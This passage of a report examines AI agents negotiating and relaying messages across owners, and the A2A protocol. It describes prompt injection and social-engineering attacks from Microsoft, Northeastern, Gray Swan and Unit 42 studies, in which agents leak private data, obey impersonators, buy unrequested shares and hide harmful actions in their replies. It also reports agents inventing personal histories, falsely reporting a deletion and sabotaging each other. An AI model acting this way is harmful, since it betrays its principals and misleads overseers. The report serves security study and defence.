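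Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants did not know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had completed a survey.

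Opus was the better negotiator. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, 30% higher than the $18.63 between two Opus agents, but the two averages may cover different mixes of goods. A safer comparison uses the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05.

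Two of the sales show how this happened. When Opus sold a laboratory-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for only $40, losing the owner $20 before any other agent replied, and then accepted $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller, but the same buyer got it for $38 when Haiku was selling.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal and each end of the scale meant that one side had done badly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. An average near the middle is weak evidence by itself, because deals that seem unfair to opposite sides can cancel out. The participants' rankings of their results from all four markets are more informative. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the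 Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

These people saw the results side by side, which a real customer never does, and many still didn't prefer the better negotiator. That may be reasonable, since someone who wanted a bike may care more about getting one than about saving a few dollars. But it means customer satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains.

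For trade between businesses, the percentage loss could be much smaller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises a simulation of retail bargaining by a team that included Jiaxin Pei and Sandy Pentland. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. On the heater order, 2% is $180, while a gap like Project Deal's would cost the retailer about $1,100. The lower figure is probably the better guide for new heaters, because used household goods have no list price and so leave more room for haggling. In the same simulation, sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Profit is only a fraction of the price, so the higher percentage doesn't show that sellers lose more than buyers.

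Other research suggests that a better model doesn't always bargain better. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* showed how much a seller could improve through training on one task. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the more capable models did not bargain better. The people adapted to the situation, but the models went to one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible and stuck to fixed points, regardless of which side had more power. Opus's advantage over Haiku is therefore evidence only about those two models. A retailer can't assume that the model that leads on programming or mathematics will also get the best price.

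### Instructions, invented details and missing information

Project Deal also seems to contradict the MIT results on instructions. Some employees asked for a tough negotiator that would make low opening offers, and others wanted to come across as kind to their colleagues. Buyers with aggressive agents did not pay less. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in the interview, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this.

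One explanation is the effort that went into the instructions. MIT's entrants spent days testing and revising theirs for a contest, while Anthropic's employees described a style in an interview that lasted less than ten minutes. A remark such as "negotiate hard" may change an agent's tone without giving it a plan. *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, supports the view that authorship matters. Who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. Results were no more alike when agents negotiated than when people negotiated for themselves.

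Agents in Project Deal could carry out a style with great commitment. An employee named Rowan asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. His agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike, then pleaded poverty and got one down from $75 to $65. The plea was false and irrelevant to the price, but it would be silly to call it fraud, because every reader could tell that the cowboy was a joke. A supplier's agent would be lying if it used the same tactic in plain prose, by falsely claiming that the firm would close without this order. Rowan's agent also named its budget before it had seen an offer, which is the kind of disclosure that wiped out the whole gain of Liu's negotiator.

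One agent went further and invented a personal history, without instructions to deceive. Two agents were arranging a free day out with an employee's dog when one apologised for its late reply, blamed a move to a new home and added a remark about its chairs. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person writing online. The invention did no harm, and the outing took place. But the same habit could lead a supplier's agent to invent a satisfied customer or a recent inspection, and a buyer would have no way to tell.

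In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then pitched, haggled and traded on an open floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

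For the typical agent, the two orders matched on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but the agents still got nearly two in five pairs wrong. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

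The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. But both results cover only the instructions Anthropic tried, and a contest like MIT's might have produced better instructions.

An agent that lacks information can seem to have been outnegotiated. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. No one had misled his agent, and its choice matched his taste perfectly, but it had no information about what he already owned. Similarly, a retailer left with 100 heaters it can't sell should first check whether its agent had the stock figures.

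Agents also lose money by ignoring limits that they do know. In an example from the Stanford study, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but paid $900, overspending by $400. Liu's tests suggest that such failures are routine for the models tested. The tests are based on five duties that human agents owe under US law, three of which a negotiator must meet to pass. It must not accept terms below the user's limit, must ask before exceeding its authority, and must keep the user's secrets. Of the agreements the 17 models reached, 48% broke at least one duty. A carefully written rule-based agent passed in 92% of the scenarios, so the tasks were feasible. Warnings in the prompt and an added software check did little to help the one model on which Liu tried them.

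### How far one vendor's markets can stand for many

The agents on both sides of Anthropic's two markets ran on Anthropic's models. Haiku is weaker than Opus, but Anthropic trained both, presumably with similar ideas about honesty and courtesy. One seller's agent in Project Deal expressed delight that its ping-pong balls would go to "a fellow Claude". An agent from another vendor might be treated less warmly, or might exploit such friendliness. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about dealings between agents from different vendors. MIT's competition has the same limitation because every agent ran on a single OpenAI model.

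The participants were also colleagues spending money from their employer. Anthropic acknowledges that its market was not especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that businesses may learn to optimise for agents' attention and may use prompt injection. Some sellers in Microsoft's simulated shops did use such tactics, and Bansal and colleagues found large differences in how well models resisted them. In an open market, a weak agent could be both worse at haggling and easier to deceive.

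Anthropic's experiments show how hard the gap is to notice. The company could measure it because it controlled both sides and could rerun the same trades with a different model. In an open market no vendor can do this, so a retailer sees only the price from its own negotiation and never learns what another agent would have paid.

### Is anyone wronged by a bad bargain?

Suppose the retailer's agent pays $97 each for 100 heaters, when an agent running on a better model would have paid $90. The supplier's agent asked for more and waited. It told the truth, sent no hidden instructions and did not know which model it was facing. The retailer approves the order because it would pay $100 per heater elsewhere. Nobody will tell the retailer that it paid $700 more than it would have with the better model.

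There is a good case that nobody has wronged the retailer. The $20 between the two sides' limits belonged to neither of them beforehand, and the deal left the retailer better off than no deal would have. People have always differed in bargaining skill, and someone who pays too much for a used car has no complaint against a seller who merely held firm. That holds even if the buyer never finds out what the seller would have accepted. Most buyers don't, and we don't think the seller should tell them.

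The retailer also saved effort in exchange for its $700. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat the use of an agent as a trade-off between the quality of the decision and the effort saved. A shop owner who no longer spends a day telephoning suppliers may reasonably accept a slightly worse price. The supplier, for its part, deploys an agent to get a good price for itself. If that agent had to hold back whenever the buyer's agent seemed weak, it would be failing the supplier, and every buyer would have a reason to make its agent seem weak.

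The opposing argument is that a retailer can't notice when its agent bargains badly. A person who haggles badly can learn from it, ask a friend to do it or shop where prices are fixed, but only if they suspect something went wrong. Project Deal's participants could see their results, and many still suspected nothing. If customers can't tell a weak negotiator from a strong one, they won't switch, so competition gives vendors little reason to improve.

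The loss is also more systematic than that of a bad human haggler, who has good days and sometimes meets other bad hagglers. A weak model gets a worse deal every time, for everyone who uses it. A better model may cost more, in which case small shops and poorer households would pay a little extra on each transaction to those who could afford one, even though no single deal would look unfair. Philosophers have long argued that a bargain can be exploitative even when both parties gain, if one profits unfairly from the other's weakness. On that view, the retailer's $3 gain per heater doesn't show that the deal was fair.

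This second case is a convincing complaint about the market, but it does not identify anything the supplier did wrong. A high asking price gives any buyer, human or software, the same information and the same chance to refuse. Inject+Voss's fake system instruction is different because it works only if a model mistakes the other side's words for a command. Most of the tactics in these experiments fall fairly clearly into one of these two categories.

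The line between hard bargaining and manipulation blurs once the supplier's agent recognises the model on the other side. Suppose the agent has learned that buyers running on a certain model always give in after the third refusal, and it refuses three times whenever it meets one. Even if every statement it makes is true, it is exploiting a known weakness of the model, which counts as manipulation under this report's definition. A defender could answer that experienced human negotiators read their opponents too, but they learn the habits of one opponent, not of every business that runs on the same model. There is no settled custom for deciding whether the tactic is acceptable. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should behave when they negotiate for people.

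The retailer has a stronger claim against the vendor of its own agent, because it paid that vendor for representation. If the agent told the supplier that the retailer could go up to $100, it failed at the most basic part of its job, as a human buyer would by revealing the budget. If it only haggled a little less well than its rivals, the complaint is weaker, because vendors don't promise the best negotiator in the market, and it depends on what the vendor knew and claimed. Even if no agent misled another, a vendor has misled its customer if it tested its cheap and expensive models against each other, found a gap of 12% and advertised both as expert negotiators.

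The retailer currently bears the loss in all these versions because it accepted the price. Approval by a person would not have helped, since $97 looks acceptable to someone who doesn't know that $90 was possible. A vendor could reduce the problem by publishing how its agents perform against several others from the same starting positions. The marketplace operator could do this more credibly because it sees prices from many negotiations over the same heater, and it could tell the retailer that other buyers had paid $90 that week.

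## Harmful messages passed between agents with different owners

When two agents negotiate, each side has a copy of everything the other sent. But agents also pass on requests, warnings and documents, so a harmful message can travel through several of them and reach an owner who never dealt with the person who first sent it. Two research groups studied this in 2026 by putting agents on shared networks and letting people attack them.

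### One message that reached six agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they could then post in a forum, send direct messages, transfer money or trade goods. They had been conversing for weeks before the attacks. The platform had basic protections, including a 30-minute wait between posts and a voting system that cut low-rated agents off from certain tools.

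In one experiment, the attacker sent only one message, to one agent. The message, framed as a game, asked the agent to send back private data from its principal's wallet and pass the game on. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limit. The six principals lost private data and had to pay for more than 100 language model calls.

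Microsoft gives only one success rate, six out of six, which comes from one message in one small group. Microsoft Research has since contrasted the network with its simulated market, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection, and says that even GPT-5 struggled in the network. The contrast suggests that networks are harder to defend, but it can't show how much the network itself mattered, because the model and the attacks also differed.

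Other attacks exploited the way agents rely on each other's opinions. The attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another, then nudged a few more to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. A heater supplier could use the same method against a rival in any marketplace where agents rate sellers. Louck and colleagues propose a check that stops a seller from making claims about its competitors, but it would probably miss this attack because the claims would come from agents with no stake in the sale.

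The attacker also registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same target about an invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Microsoft reports that many agents complied but does not give the proportion. One handed over summaries of its private conversations with five other agents, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. These agents had tried to verify the claim, but they asked only agents that belonged to the attacker.

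Some agents refused, and one objected that "a chorus is not a credential". A few became more cautious over time, although nobody had told them to look out for attacks. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but Microsoft didn't measure how much the manifesto helped. The agents also seem to have picked it up much as they did the false accusation, by reading popular posts.

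The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risks from misaligned ideas and behaviour spreading between agents are currently easy to mitigate. Deliberate attackers may be harder to stop, because they can change their message when it fails.

### What strangers persuaded agents to do

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied fewer agents in more detail in *Agents of Chaos*. The team, centred on Northeastern University, set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a computer's command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The researchers made most of their requests as "non-owners", people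 with no authority over the agent.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, provided it didn't look harmful. One agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be short of time. Most of the emails had nothing to do with him, and Ash later gave him the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused when asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email, but revealed the number when asked for the whole email. Its refusal seems to have depended on how the request sounded rather than on what information would be disclosed.

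An attacker also succeeded by impersonating Ash's owner. When he first changed his display name to the owner's, Ash noticed that the underlying account was different and refused to help. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. Ash accepted the false name there, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave him administrative access.

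One attack spread from agent to agent. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document, and later additions led Ash to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the server. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis, without instructions to do so from the attacker or in the document. Agents pass on useful knowledge in the same way. In another test, one agent taught a second how to download research papers. A rule against sharing documents would therefore block useful exchanges as well as attacks.

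The agents withstood some attacks. One refused to broadcast disguised instructions to other agents. Another noticed a researcher making the same series of requests to it and to a second agent, and its warning made the second agent stricter. Both also rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They checked the claim by asking the owner's chat account, one of the accounts the email said was compromised. Their conclusion was right, but the check was circular, like the one that failed in Microsoft's invented audit.

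Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their cases don't show how often they do. The agents had few restrictions, the software was at an early stage, and people prompted most of what the agents did. A consumer product with tighter controls might do better.

These agents also had access to Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents. It registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Microsoft Research describes an unnamed early agents-only network that was flooded with spam and scams soon after launch. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Microsoft Research report how many agents acted on a manipulative post. False stories can spread on Moltbook, however. After Ash posted about how it had protected a secret, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The password was fictional, and the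 researcher who supplied it had asked Ash to delete it.

### Whether the user would notice

An owner who reads only an agent's final reply may have no reason to suspect an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that tested this. The 464 participants tried about 272,000 prompt injections on 13 models, through material such as emails, files and web pages. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user wanted to post a five-star review, and the attacker tried to make the agent post a one-star review and then report that it had posted the five-star one.

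The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include many attempts by people who were still experimenting. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

Taking a harmful action and hiding it were partly separate behaviours. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also met the competition's standard for concealment. Opus 4.5 rarely took the action, and when it did, its reply met that standard 23.7% of the time. Users would not necessarily have noticed the remaining attacks. Some scenarios also required a false explanation, so a reply could fall short of the standard without giving any visible clue, and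 a busy user may overlook a clue. The full log of an agent's actions would reveal more, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for most people to check.

In the heater case, a supplier's hidden instruction might make the buying agent ignore all other bids. The agent could then report that it had compared three suppliers and that $90 was the best price, so the retailer would have no reason to open the log.

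Newer models seem to resist these attacks better, at least within one family. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all the models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to agents in use now. The competition also gave attackers advantages they would often lack. They could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had turned off vendors' additional filters. But each attack had only one chance, whereas a counterparty agent can read the reply and try again.

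These rates can't simply be multiplied to predict what happens in a chain. If each agent independently had an 8.5% chance of giving in, a message would get past six in a row about four times in ten million. Microsoft's message got past all six, but its agents received the request directly from a peer instead of finding it hidden in a document. Agents also don't fail independently, because a message that works on one model often works on others. In the rerun, the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition, but none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A single resistant agent could therefore stop a message, but only if the message has to pass through it.

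By contrast, every agent in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) was a Claude model. In one test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify that scout because its reports contradicted the others. When the lying was worst, the Mythos 5 model still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. But agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 independently picked the same name for a piece of work. If one of them falls for a message, many others probably will too. An open network with agents from many vendors may be less uniform, although many of those agents will still run on the same popular models.

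### Why a chain is hard to trace

In another of Microsoft's experiments, the attacker sought personal details about a principal without contacting that person or their agent. The attacker asked a second agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for the target's agent and report back. The second agent wrote its own friendlier, more detailed request, with no trace of the attacker, rather than forwarding the original. Over five messages, the target's agent disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, which the second agent passed on.

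The go-between gave the target's agent false information only because the attacker had misled it first. The go-between's owner didn't know this was happening. Microsoft Research points out that an agent has no built-in way to distinguish helping a peer from relaying an attack, and that only someone who can follow messages across the whole network can see the pattern.

The same could happen with the heaters. Suppose the supplier wants to know the most the retailer would pay. Its agent asks a delivery company's agent to confirm the details of an upcoming order, including the budget. The delivery agent writes to the retailer's buying agent, learns that the limit is $100 per heater, and passes this on to the supplier's agent. The supplier then refuses to go below $99, and the retailer pays $900 more for 100 heaters than it would have at $90.

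Each message looks like ordinary business. The retailer's records contain a question from a delivery company it uses, and the delivery company's records contain a customer's request and a completed task. Only the supplier knows why it wanted the figure, and it has no reason to tell anyone. The retailer may never investigate, because $99 is within its limit.

Even if the retailer becomes suspicious, it must start with its own log and then ask each company in turn for the next log. A company may refuse because its log contains records of other customers' business, or it may have already deleted the log. Searching for matching text won't help when each agent has rewritten the request. Microsoft could reconstruct its chain because it ran the platform and had launched the attack itself.

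The records may also be wrong. Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting tasks sabotaged each other's work. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's, so an investigator who believed the disguise would have blamed the wrong agent.

Microsoft recommends limiting how far and how fast messages can spread, and recording which agent sent each message and to whom. A limit on the number of times a message can be passed on would have stopped the game after a few agents, but not the onboarding request, which went through only one intermediary. Tracing that request would require an identifier that stays with a task even when an agent rewrites it. A shared protocol such as Agent2Agent could carry one, though its sessions have weaknesses. An attacker could still start with a new identifier. The trail would then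 lead only to the account that first contacted an honest agent, which is enough only if someone has verified who owns that account.

Tracing helps assign blame afterwards, but prevention doesn't depend on it. The target's agent could have refused to send medical details to anyone its principal had not approved, regardless of who asked or why. Meta's Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, could make this check. The check would have to examine the information being sent, because a request for an entire email, like the one that defeated Jarvis, can sound harmless.

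### Who is responsible when everyone is known

Responsibility can be hard to assign even without a chain. The researcher who gave Ash the fictional password asked the agent to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, and did so after she approved twice. The reset wiped only Ash's local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall, and left the password on the email provider's server.

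Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw, the provider of the model, or the agent itself, but they don't choose among them. The agent can't pay for anything, which leaves the four human or corporate parties.

Responsibility in this case may be less of an open question than the paper suggests. The researcher is an obvious party to hold responsible because she approved a drastic step on an account that wasn't hers. The paper also lists unrestricted command-line access among the team's own choices, which is a reason to hold those who deployed the agent responsible before the developers of OpenClaw. The model provider's share of responsibility is harder to judge. A model that agrees to destroy its owner's email access for a stranger has a serious weakness, but the provider didn't decide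 who could give this agent orders.

When a harmful message passes through a chain of agents, the person most at fault may be impossible to find, and a court would have to decide whether the first message caused the loss after other agents had reinterpreted it. The owner of an intermediary agent neither gained from the harm nor knew about it, though it allowed its agent to take tasks from strangers. Unless someone else can be made to pay, the loss stays with the principal whose data or money the agent gave away. That principal can at least identify the vendor of its own agent, and its complaint against the vendor is much the same as that of a retailer whose buying agent obeys a seller's hidden instruction.

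## What the Agent2Agent protocol checks and what it does not

In those attacks, one team set up the platform or chat server that the agents shared. Agents from unrelated companies need a common way to find and message each other, and the most widely backed one is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The project froze the current version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. Its technical steering committee includes AWS, Cisco and Google, according to Microsoft (2026).

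More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often agents whose owners don't know each other trade over it. In one of the largest uses described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei's phone assistant passes tasks to agents inside apps such as WeChat. Those companies chose to work together, which makes trust much easier than in an open market.

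### An exchange from start to finish

In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does it is the server. In the space heater example, the retailer's buying agent would be the client and the supplier's selling agent would be the server.

The buying agent first has to find the supplier's agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to do this: look for a file at a standard location on the supplier's website, search a catalogue of agents, or use a saved address. There is no standard catalogue, so a retailer that doesn't already know its suppliers depends on whoever compiled the catalogue it uses.

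The agent card is a file that lists the agent's name, description, skills, message address and accepted login methods. The supplier writes all of this, and most of it is free text. The card does not have to name the company that provides the agent, and it has no standard field for test results or for the largest deal the agent may make.

The next step is authentication. In production, the two agents must use an encrypted connection, and the client should check the certificate that ties the server to its web domain. The client also needs credentials, such as a key or a login token, which it gets outside A2A from the supplier or a login service. The server must check these credentials on every request.

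The buying agent can now ask for a quote on 100 heaters. The selling agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". Each message in the task can contain text, files, links or structured data. If the selling agent needs a delivery address, it marks the task as waiting for input, and the buying agent replies under the same identifier.

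If the selling agent needs a credential or a person's approval, it can mark the task as waiting for authorisation. The buying agent can then agree, refuse, negotiate or pass the request to someone else. Ghumare notes that changing the status doesn't itself authorise anything, and that a credential given for one interruption should not be assumed to cover later messages. Credentials should also be sent outside the conversation, because otherwise every agent in a chain could read them.

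The selling agent returns its result, such as a written quote, in an "artifact" (the specification's term) and closes the task. A2A has no message types for offers, counteroffers or acceptances, so two companies that want to negotiate must do so in prose or agree on their own format.

### Links to tools and other protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, whereas A2A connects it to another agent. The supplier's agent might use MCP to look up its stock and A2A to tell the retailer's agent what it found. The security company Palo Alto Networks says that an MCP server usually handles each request separately and doesn't run on an AI model. An A2A server can remember the conversation and use a model to adapt its next message, which gives a dishonest server more ways to manipulate the other agent.

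IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a competing protocol for messages between agents, merged into A2A in August 2025. Most of the other active projects cover functions that A2A leaves out. AGNTCY runs a directory for finding agents, A2CN is a draft set of rules for negotiation, and the Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to handle authority to pay.

### What a signed agent card proves

Anyone who can alter a card on its way to the buyer can redirect the buyer's messages to a different agent. Version 1.0 therefore specifies how to sign cards. The supplier converts the card to a standard form and signs it with a private key. The buyer's software converts the card it received to the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the price list's address or added a skill.

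A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed that exact card. As Ghumare points out, a signature by itself doesn't establish identity, although the Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a form of identity verification. A fraudster could publish a card under a well-known heater maker's name and sign it with his own key. The card may also include the address where the buyer can fetch the public key, and the fraudster would choose that address too. The buyer needs an independent way to connect the key with the company, such as a list of keys it already trusts. Official work on agent identity may eventually make this easier.

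Signing an agent's card and checking the signature are both optional. In AG2, a software framework for building agents, a server's owner has to turn signing on and a client's owner has to turn checking on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. The signature also does not cover the agent's conduct. A supplier can change its agent's model or instructions without changing the card.

### Four questions about a message

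When a retailer receives a message from a supplier's agent, A2A only partly verifies who sent it, whether anyone altered it, and whether the sender had authority. It does not check whether the content is true and fair.

| Question | What A2A provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | A certificate for the server's web domain; credentials for the client | Whether the company behind the domain or account is the one it claims to be |
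| Did anyone alter it? | Encryption on the way; an optional signature on the agent card | Proof afterwards, because individual messages have no standard signature |
| Was the sender authorised? | The server must check what each client may see and do | Whether either agent may commit its company to a deal |
| Is it true and fair? | Nothing | Everything |

The gap in the second row matters in a dispute. Encryption stops an outsider from changing a message in transit, but doesn't stop either company from editing its own copy later. A2A keeps a task history, but the server decides which messages go into it. In the heater order, the supplier's agent may therefore leave out its own false deadline. The retailer should keep its own log, though the supplier can deny that an unsigned copy is accurate.

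Authorisation can mean permission to access tasks or permission to make commitments. The supplier's server must stop the retailer from opening another customer's tasks. The supplier can't learn from that check whether the buying agent may spend $9,000, and the retailer can't learn whether the selling agent may promise a two-year warranty. The specification leaves such policies to each company.

### A research assistant that bought shares

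Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, built two demonstrations of how a remote agent can misuse a conversation that began with a legitimate request. A user talked to a financial assistant that could see the user's portfolio and buy shares. When the user asked for news about the AI market, the financial assistant passed the request to a research assistant that Unit 42 had made malicious.

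In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions before it delivered the news. In answering them, the financial assistant revealed the user's earlier conversation, its own instructions and details of its tools. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final reply. In the second demonstration, the research assistant slipped in extra requirements, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user had not asked for. The user received the news summary both times, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

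The financial assistant treated the other agent's requests as necessary for the job. A2A delivered every message correctly, and Palo Alto Networks accepts that the attack exposes no flaw in the protocol. The same attack could work over any system that lets agents hold a continuing conversation. The company had not seen a real attack of this kind, and two demonstrations can't show how often it would succeed.

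Its main proposed defence is to ask the user before any sensitive action, through a fixed screen or a phone notification that the model can't influence. This would have given the user a chance to stop the share purchase, but it would not have stopped the leak unless the software also treated answering another agent's questions as sensitive. A user who had to approve every answer would soon stop reading them.

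Palo Alto Networks also suggests comparing each incoming message with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts. This check is better suited to catching data theft and unrelated purchases than dishonest selling. While a request to buy shares stands out in a conversation about news, a false deadline wouldn't seem off-topic in a conversation about buying heaters, because deadlines are normal in a sale.

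The company also proposes showing users what their agents are doing and requiring signed agent cards. It concedes that signatures can't stop a trusted agent from being turned against its partners. Signatures would help against an impostor, but the research assistant didn't need to impersonate anyone.

### A poor deal in which every message verified

Suppose a company adds the missing checks to A2A. Its agent can still get a bad price, as the MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026) shows. The alliance, an industry group for business software, built a prototype in which a retailer needs 100 tents. The retailer's agent may pay up to $94 each and must keep that figure secret. Four suppliers' agents offer tents:

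| Supplier | Lowest price it would accept | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | $86 | Concedes steadily under pressure |
| Cascade | $89 | Opens lower than Summit and drops faster |
| Alpine | $95 | Barely moves |
| RidgeLine | Not given | Advertises the best prices, but its credentials fail |

The messages travel over A2A. The team added digital credentials that show whether an agent is authorized to make commitments for its employer, negotiation rules based on the A2CN draft, and a signed record that each side keeps of its own half of the conversation. The identity checks worked as intended. The buying agent never sent RidgeLine a message, even though RidgeLine had the most attractive prices in the directory.

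The buyer did less well on price. In 20 early runs, before there was a competitive supplier, it paid $91.88 per tent on average and the full $94 three times. Each deal was with a verified supplier at a permitted price, so anyone who saw only one would have thought it a success. In the later standard run, the buyer chose Cascade at $91.68 over Summit's final offer of $92.24, which saved $56 on 100 tents. But the retailer still paid $568 more than it would have at the lowest price Summit would accept, which the retailer had no way of knowing.

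In the early runs the buyer did badly because it had no rival offer to use as leverage, not because anyone had manipulated it. The team later let it quote one supplier's standing price to another without naming the supplier who offered it. The team also had to stop the buyer from accepting the first adequate offer, which is the same weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in Microsoft's market. The buyer now waits until every supplier has given a final answer.

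Any payment above $9,100 needed a person's consent, so the standard run, at $9,168, always stopped for approval. But as with the overpriced heaters, that person had little reason to refuse a price below the limit.

The prototype's best lesson for protecting a buyer is its automated test for leaks of the buyer's secret limit, which blocks the software's release if a private figure appears in an outgoing message. The test compares values instead of matching text, because the model had once written a figure as "9.168k" and once in unusual full-width digits. This is a practical way to address the leaks Liu found in many negotiating agents, but it can't catch an agent that reveals its limit through the pattern of its offers.

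### Should a protocol carry rules or records?

Some critics want A2A to build in more safeguards. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), which predates version 1.0, proposes adding user consent and short-lived, narrow credentials to the protocol itself, arguing that some agents will lack safeguards that stay optional. *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection*, by the security vendor grith, makes a similar complaint about version 1.0 and its optional signatures. The title slightly overstates the case, because the specification does tell developers to sanitise content against injection attacks. However, the specification gives no method for spotting an instruction to a model written in ordinary prose.

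In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) call for shared infrastructure to monitor agents and work out who caused a harm. Unlike Microsoft Research's test platform, an open network has no single owner who could do this alone.

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* attributes the main risks to the way companies implement and use A2A, which supports keeping the protocol itself a neutral carrier. The Agentic AI Foundation adds a political argument. It points out that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, who stay together only because none of them controls the project. This is an argument for neutral governance, and a neutrally governed protocol could still contain rules. But the competitors may never agree on what counts as unfair selling, even if they can agree on a message format.

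Shared logs might also expose a retailer's negotiated prices to other companies. The MACH Alliance avoided this by having each side keep its own signed record. If the two companies compare their records after a dispute, the offer and the acceptance should contain identical terms.

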